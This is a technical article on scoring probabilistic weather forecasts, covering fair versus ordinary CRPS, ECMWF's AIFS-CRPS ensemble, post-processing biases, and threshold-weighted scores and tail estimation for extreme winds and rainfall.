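The newest weather models produce only samples. A neural network takes the state of the atmosphere and a set of random numbers and returns one possible later state, and new random numbers give another. To find the density of an outcome, a computer would have to add up the contributions of every set of random numbers that leads to it. The CRPS can be estimated from the sampled members alone, but the ordinary formula is biased when there are few of them.

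Suppose M members and the observation are all independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated. The average distance between a member and the observation is 2/√π, or 1.128. The average distance between two different members is the same, but the zero self-distances in the ordinary formula lower it to 1.128(1 − 1/M). Subtracting half of this from 1.128 gives

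average ordinary CRPS = 0.564 (1 + 1/M)

With 10 members, the ensemble CRPS averages 0.621, while the CRPS of the distribution itself averages 0.564. The fair CRPS corrects for the zero differences between each member and itself, and averages 0.564 for any ensemble size M.

The bias matters little when comparing ensembles of the same size, but in training it makes the ensemble too narrow. The table shows the standard deviation that minimises each expected score when the true standard deviation is 1. The last column is for the almost fair CRPS, a compromise.

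| Members | Ordinary CRPS of a calibrated ensemble | Best spread, ordinary | Best spread, fair | Best spread, almost fair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.846 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.705 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.621 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.575 | 0.96 | 1 | 1.00 |

ECMWF faced this choice when it built its machine-learned ensemble, the AIFS, because running even a few copies of a global model in training takes a lot of computation. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (*AIFS-CRPS*, 2024) trained one version with four members on a grid of about 110 km and another with only two members on a grid of about 30 km. With the ordinary CRPS, the best-scoring two-member ensemble would have little more than a third of the correct spread.

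The fair CRPS also has a weakness, because if all members but one equal the observation, the score is zero whatever the value of the remaining member. With two members, the score is zero whenever the observation lies between them, and otherwise it equals the distance to the nearer one. The average over many cases still has its minimum at the right distribution, but training cannot correct the members from a single case with a score of zero. Lang and colleagues feared that the low-precision arithmetic common in training would make such cases more frequent.

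They therefore used 95% of the fair score plus 5% of the ordinary one. By the calculation behind the table, this makes the ideal normal ensemble about 2% too narrow with four members and 5% too narrow with two. They also rearranged the formula as a sum of terms that are never negative, one for each pair of members:

|xⱼ − y| + |xₖ − y| − (1 − ε)|xⱼ − xₖ|

where ε is 0.05/M. This avoids subtracting two large and nearly equal totals, which loses precision.

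Training began with forecasts one six-hour step ahead and extended to 72 hours, with the model using its own output as input for each later step. The members all started from the same analysis, so their spread came only from their random inputs. A model trained on squared error blurs small-scale detail as the forecast goes on, because squared error penalizes a misplaced storm more than a smooth forecast. The CRPS-trained members kept realistic detail throughout, and in ECMWF's own tests the ensemble beat the physics-based one for most variables and lead times up to 15 days.

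According to Kocsis and Baran, AIFS-CRPS is the version the ECMWF runs operationally. It replaced an experimental version based on diffusion, which generates forecasts by removing noise step by step. They found that, before post-processing, the physics-based ensemble predicted wind speed at weather stations substantially better than AIFS-CRPS at every lead time. A good score against gridded analyses evidently does not guarantee a good score at weather stations, which is one reason a model trained on the CRPS still needs correction.

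### When the members depend on one another

The fair CRPS is fair only if the members are independent draws, given the starting state. The AIFS meets this condition in training, since each member gets its own random numbers and never sees the others. Many post-processing methods break it. Christopher Roberts of the ECMWF examines the consequences in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, beginning with a simple correction that changes each member x to

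a + bx̄ + c(x − x̄)

where x̄ is the mean of the members. The corrected members all contain x̄, so they share its sampling error.

Roberts worked out the best coefficients for simulated normal forecasts that needed no correction. The ratio of spread to error should be 1, and so should the ratio of the members' total variance to the variance of the observations.

| Members | Ordinary CRPS: spread/error | Ordinary CRPS: variance ratio | Fair CRPS: spread/error | Fair CRPS: variance ratio | Fair score reached |
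| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 2.45 | 2.25 | 0.446 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.24 | 1.14 | 0.556 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.564 |

The uncorrected forecasts were already perfect and had a fair score of 0.564. With three members, the correction lowers this to 0.446 by making the ensemble more than twice as wide as it should be. The score falls because widening the members about their own mean, x̄, increases their distances from the observation less than it would if they were independent, while the term subtracted for the distances between members grows by the full amount. With two members, widening the ensemble always lowers the score, so the best spread is infinite.

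Roberts then found the same fault in a neural network, the ensemble transformer, an existing post-processing method that adjusts each member using information from all the others. He trained it with the fair CRPS on weekly mean temperatures from ECMWF forecasts for 1959 to 2017, using either nine members or three chosen at random. With nine members, the spread was about 20% larger than the error, close to the 27% given by the formula for the linear correction. With three members, the ratio of spread to error reached 2.8, and both grew to ten times their values in the raw forecasts.

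He compared it with a network of the same design that exchanges information between lead times but treats each member separately. The second network's spread matched its error whether it trained on three members or nine, and its score improved by almost the same amount for ensembles of nine and 100. Most of that improvement came from removing bias. With bias excluded, its forecasts for the first week were slightly worse than the raw ones, so he presents it as a demonstration of the principle and does not recommend it for operational use.

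After the same removal of average errors, the ensemble transformer looked significantly better than both the raw forecasts and the rival network in weeks two to six when tested with nine members. When tested with 100 members from the same forecasting system, it looked worse than the raw forecasts. A method that links the members can therefore improve its fair CRPS on new data while its forecasts get worse. Detecting this requires a separate check of spread against error or a test with a much larger ensemble.

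## Fitting forecasts of extreme events

Storm warnings depend on the upper tail of the predictive distribution, where training data are scarcest. A minimum CRPS fit is robust because it hardly depends on how far out an observation lies, but this is a doubtful advantage for storm warnings. An observation five standard deviations above the forecast may be a one-off failure of the weather model, which should not affect other forecasts, or it may be the kind of storm that warnings are for.

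One argument against maximum likelihood is that a short record contains only a few extremes, so they are a noisy guide to the next one. If the assumed family of distributions is wrong, widening every forecast to allow for a few storms also distorts the probabilities of moderately strong winds, which are far more common.

### What a wrong tail costs under each score

Suppose a forecast distribution is correct up to a wind speed that is exceeded with probability p, but has the wrong shape above it. Let K be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and forecast distributions conditional on exceeding that speed, and let C be the integrated squared difference between the two conditional distribution functions. The error worsens the expected log score by pK and the expected CRPS by p²C. If the speed is exceeded once in 100 cases, the log score weights K by 1/100 and the CRPS weights C by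 1/10,000.

The CRPS can still detect the error, because the random variation in the score difference shrinks as well. Under either score, the number of exceedances needed to detect a given tail error hardly depends on how rare they are. The factor p² matters when the distribution family cannot fit both ordinary and extreme cases. Minimizing the CRPS will then give a badly wrong tail if that slightly improves the forecasts for ordinary days.

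### Peak wind at Valkenburg

*Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* compares maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS estimation on observed extremes. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir modelled the daily maximum gust at Valkenburg, a Dutch weather station, for 3,104 days between January 2001 and July 2009. The station recorded gusts in whole metres per second, so they added uniform random noise to make the values continuous.

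Their predictors were same-day observations from the same station, including mean wind speed, rainfall and air pressure, rather than ensemble forecasts, so the model estimated a gust that had already happened. Such estimates are useful where a station records mean wind but not gusts, and output from a weather model could replace the observations. The comparison therefore tests the estimation methods on extremes, but without forecast errors in the predictors.

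Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir fitted a GEV whose location depended on five predictors and whose scale depended on three of them. They kept the shape the same for every day, because letting it vary makes all the estimates much less certain. They fitted the model by maximum likelihood, by minimum CRPS and by a Bayesian method, which averages the forecast over many plausible parameter values instead of choosing one set. They predicted each year using the model fitted to all the other years.

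They first ran BFGS alongside a second optimiser and kept the better result, but this became unstable as they added predictors. They then switched to simulated annealing, which was slower but more reliable. It is a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point, so it can escape a local minimum.

The table compares the three fits with a standard engineering method, which assumes that the gust's excess over the mean wind, divided by the mean wind, has a log-normal distribution. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of exceeding a threshold and the outcome (1 if the gust exceeded it, 0 if not), multiplied here by 100.

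| Method | Mean CRPS (m/s) | Mean log score | Brier score, 18 m/s | Brier score, 25 m/s | Mean predictive standard deviation (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GEV, maximum likelihood | 0.80 | 1.71 | 3.27 | 0.41 | 1.51 |
| GEV, minimum CRPS | 0.79 | 1.72 | 3.21 | 0.39 | 1.43 |
| GEV, Bayesian | 0.79 | 1.71 | 3.24 | 0.43 | 1.48 |
| Log-normal gust ratio | 0.90 | 1.85 | 3.70 | 0.66 | – |

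The three GEV fits performed almost equally well. Adding the predictors lowered the mean CRPS from 2.48 to about 0.80, while the choice of estimation method changed it by 0.01. The minimum CRPS fit was the sharpest, with a standard deviation 5% below that of the likelihood fit, and it had the best Brier score at 25 m/s, the threshold for a storm. But it beat the likelihood fit there by only 0.02, and each score had a standard error of 0.09. Judging by the score of a constant forecast, gusts that strong occurred on only about 27 of the 3,104 days. The three methods' errors on the same days are probably correlated, so the differences between their scores may be more certain than the individual standard errors suggest, but the study does not report standard errors for the differences.

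All three GEV fits underestimated the 1% of gusts that were largest relative to what each day's predictors implied. They did so only on days with weak or moderate mean wind. On the windiest quarter of days, the forecasts were calibrated.

The methods differed more clearly in the shape parameter, which governs the tail. Across the nine fits, its standard errors were significantly larger under minimum CRPS than under maximum likelihood, and the two methods' estimates of it were uncorrelated. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir call this weak discrimination of the shape a drawback of minimum CRPS. They also found that the CRPS depends on the GEV parameters jointly, so a change in one can largely offset a change in another. This helps explain how minimum CRPS can estimate the shape poorly and still forecast the 99th percentile as well as the other methods.

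### Why extreme cases cannot simply count for more

Giving more weight to training cases with strong winds can make forecasts of extremes worse. In *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024) multiplied each case's CRPS by a weight that grew with the observed wind speed, a scheme adapted from work on heavy rain. On test cases where the observed wind exceeded the 90th percentile, the resulting model had a 26% better CRPS than a model trained on the ordinary CRPS. But its Brier score for whether the wind would exceed that level was 18% worse, because it predicted strong winds far too often.

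Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the observation makes the score improper. The forecast with the best expected score is then the true density multiplied by the weight and rescaled. For example, if the true distribution of wind speed in m/s is N(10, 2²) and the weight is proportional to e^(y/4), the best-scoring forecast is N(11, 2²), whose mean is 1 m/s too high. Judging forecasts only on days when a storm occurred is improper for the same reason.

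The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011, avoids this by weighting the possible outcomes instead of the cases:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx, over x > τ

The ordinary CRPS integrates the Brier score over all thresholds, while the threshold-weighted CRPS used here includes only thresholds above τ. It remains proper because the weight does not depend on the observation. It also equals the ordinary CRPS computed after censoring both the forecast and the observation at τ.

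For a forecast of N(10, 2²) and a threshold of τ = 14 m/s, every observation below τ gets the same score of 0.0002, whether it is 3 or 13 m/s. An observation of 18 m/s gets 3.97. The score depends on the forecast below τ only through the total probability it puts there.

### Training on the threshold-weighted CRPS

Wessel and colleagues used this score to fit EMOS models to 48-hour wind speed forecasts from the Met Office's 18-member global ensemble at 124 British stations. They trained the models on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested them on data from January 2021 to March 2022. They used truncated normal and truncated logistic distributions, and divided the stations into four groups by how windy they are.

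The thresholds were the 80th and 90th percentiles of wind speed. Training on the threshold-weighted CRPS instead of the ordinary CRPS improved the threshold-weighted CRPS by an average of about 0.8% at the 80th percentile and 1.3% at the 90th. It also made the ordinary CRPS worse. With the 90th percentile as the threshold, the ordinary CRPS worsened by 3.64% for the truncated normal and 2.85% for the truncated logistic. Wessel and colleagues call this a trade-off between the body and the tail of the distribution.

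The next table shows the percentage change in the truncated normal model's Brier score relative to training on the ordinary CRPS. Positive values are improvements.

| Threshold used for testing | Trained above the 80th percentile | Trained above the 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70th percentile | −0.62 | −3.34 |
| 80th percentile | −0.26 | −1.93 |
| 90th percentile | +0.52 | +0.10 |
| 95th percentile | +0.52 | +0.27 |

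The lower training threshold gave the better result even at the 95th percentile, probably because it left more training data. The gains are small, and they shrank near the 99th percentile. The thresholds are also well below storm strength, with a 90th percentile of 5.7 m/s for the inland group and 12.3 m/s for the most exposed coastal group.

Maximum likelihood did worse than minimum CRPS on both the ordinary and the threshold-weighted CRPS, so its sensitivity to distant observations did not help here. Both measures are versions of the CRPS, so they favour the CRPS fit. But maximum likelihood was also no better than minimum CRPS on tail calibration, a separate check of how often the wind exceeds a high threshold and by how much. Above the 90th percentile, the fit trained on the threshold-weighted score was much better calibrated than either of the other two.

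Training with the threshold-weighted CRPS needs a lot of data. When Wessel and colleagues fitted models to random subsets of stations, the score improved consistently only if a subset contained enough stations, and the higher threshold required more of them. Training at single stations, with 21 months of data, brought little benefit.

They tested two compromises at the 90th percentile:

- Minimising the ordinary CRPS plus 20 times the threshold-weighted CRPS kept nearly all of the truncated normal's gain in the tail and cut its loss in ordinary CRPS from 3.64% to 1.58%.
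- Averaging the distribution functions of the two fits, with 60% of the weight on the ordinary one, kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss. Forecasters can change this weight later without refitting either model.

Hakvoort and colleagues found the same trade-off in the Netherlands, where they trained on winter winds with a threshold of 12 m/s, about the 95th percentile. Their linear model improved the Brier score by up to about 20% at thresholds above 15 m/s, but worsened it by up to about 50% at lower ones. The uncertainty above 15 m/s was very large because only about 1% of the training observations exceeded that speed.

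Their neural networks largely avoided the trade-off. When trained with a weight that rose smoothly with wind speed, to less than twice its calm-wind value at the strongest winds, the networks improved above 12 m/s and did not get noticeably worse below it. This fits the idea that the trade-off comes from a model too rigid to fit both ranges. However, the linear model trained only above 12 m/s was the best at thresholds above 17 m/s.

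Another option is to add a penalty for poor tail calibration to the training score. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) reports that training with this penalty or with weighted scores improved tail calibration on new data, but sometimes worsened overall calibration and skill.

### What an average CRPS can show about extremes

Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, doubt that any average CRPS, weighted or not, can identify the forecast with the right tail. In one example, the true distribution is a generalised Pareto, the standard model for amounts above a high threshold, with scale 1 and shape 0.1. One forecaster halves both parameters, and another multiplies both by the same factor above 1. The table shows a factor at which the two forecasters' scores tie.

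| Forecast | Mean CRPS | Value exceeded once in 1,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The truth | 0.585 | 10.0 |
| Both parameters halved | 0.678 | 4.1 |
| Both parameters multiplied by 1.63 | 0.678 | 20.9 |

A user who saw only the CRPS could not tell which forecaster would miss storms and which would raise false alarms. The log score can also produce ties, but it distinguishes these two forecasters, since halving the parameters worsens it by 0.31 and multiplying them by 1.63 worsens it by 0.10. This is an argument for maximum likelihood for someone who fears underestimating extremes more than overestimating them.

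The example shows that comparing two wrong forecasts can be misleading. It does not show that minimum CRPS estimation gets the tail wrong, because the expected CRPS is still lowest at the true parameters.

Taillardat and colleagues also prove that, however the CRPS is weighted, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible, because it can match the true distribution up to a very high level and differ only beyond it. Brehmer and Strokorb extended the result to all proper scores in 2019, so it is no reason to prefer maximum likelihood to minimum CRPS estimation.

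Wessel and colleagues doubt that the result matters much in practice, because the proof does not establish how high the level is, and it may lie beyond anything ever observed. They also simulated 1,000 observations from a mixture of a normal and a generalised Pareto distribution. When they estimated only the Pareto shape, the ordinary CRPS identified it reliably. When they also estimated the normal's centre, the ordinary CRPS identified the centre precisely but could not identify the shape. The threshold-weighted CRPS did the opposite. The ordinary CRPS therefore has trouble with tails partly because the rest of the distribution must be estimated at the same time.

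Taillardat and colleagues propose looking at the whole distribution of CRPS values instead of their average. When an observation lies far above the forecast, its CRPS is almost exactly the observation minus a constant that depends on the forecast. The largest CRPS values therefore reflect how unpredictable extremes remain once the forecast is known. Their index compares these values with those of a climatological forecast. An index of 0 means the forecast is no better than climatology, and better forecasts have values closer to 1. For six-hour rainfall in France, the index gave higher values to methods with an explicit extreme-value tail. It works only for calibrated forecasts. In a simulation, an uncalibrated forecaster who exaggerated every risk got the highest index.

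### Estimating the tail index

For heavy-tailed quantities, another approach is to fit only the tail. An observation above a high threshold t exceeds x times t with probability approximately x^(−1/γ), which is a Pareto distribution. The tail index γ equals the GEV shape when that is positive, and a larger γ means a heavier tail. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, divide the k largest observations by the next largest one and fit γ to these ratios with a proper score. The threshold rises as the sample grows, so the fit depends more and more on the tail alone. This avoids Brehmer and Strokorb's result, which concerns scores applied to the full distribution.

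With the log score, the answer is a classical formula. The log score of a ratio r is ln γ + (1 + 1/γ) ln r, and its average is lowest at

γ = (1/k) Σ ln rᵢ

The Hill estimator is the average logarithm of the ratios of the largest values to the next largest value. If the three largest rainfalls in a record are 60, 72 and 90 mm and the fourth is 50 mm, the ratios are 1.2, 1.44 and 1.8, and the estimate is 0.38. In practice, the estimator needs far more than three values.

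The CRPS can replace the log score only if γ is below 1, because the Pareto distribution otherwise has an infinite mean. The average CRPS has normal errors in large samples only if γ is below ½. The log score works for any positive γ. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger also consider a generalisation of the CRPS that raises the distances to a power. A power below 1 extends the method to heavier tails.

Where both scores work, they perform almost equally well. By the same calculation as for the normal distribution, the efficiency of the CRPS estimate of γ is 0.97 at γ = ⅓, 0.98 at ½ and 0.88 at 0.9. In simulations with 10,000 observations and γ close to ⅓, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger used a score with a power of 1.06, which is practically the CRPS. The resulting estimates from the largest 5% of values had a variance about 4% higher than the Hill estimator's. So the CRPS can measure tails, despite its weakness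 at Valkenburg, where the fit had to estimate the shape together with the location and scale from all the days.

Even a fit to the tail alone needs far more data than a rolling training window provides. With 1,000 simulated observations and a true index of 1, the true value did not reliably get a better log score than 0.8, 1.2 or 1.5. With 100,000 observations from a Fréchet distribution (a GEV with positive shape), it always did. The method also applies only to heavy tails, so it may suit rainfall but not the gusts at Valkenburg, where most of the estimated shapes were negative.
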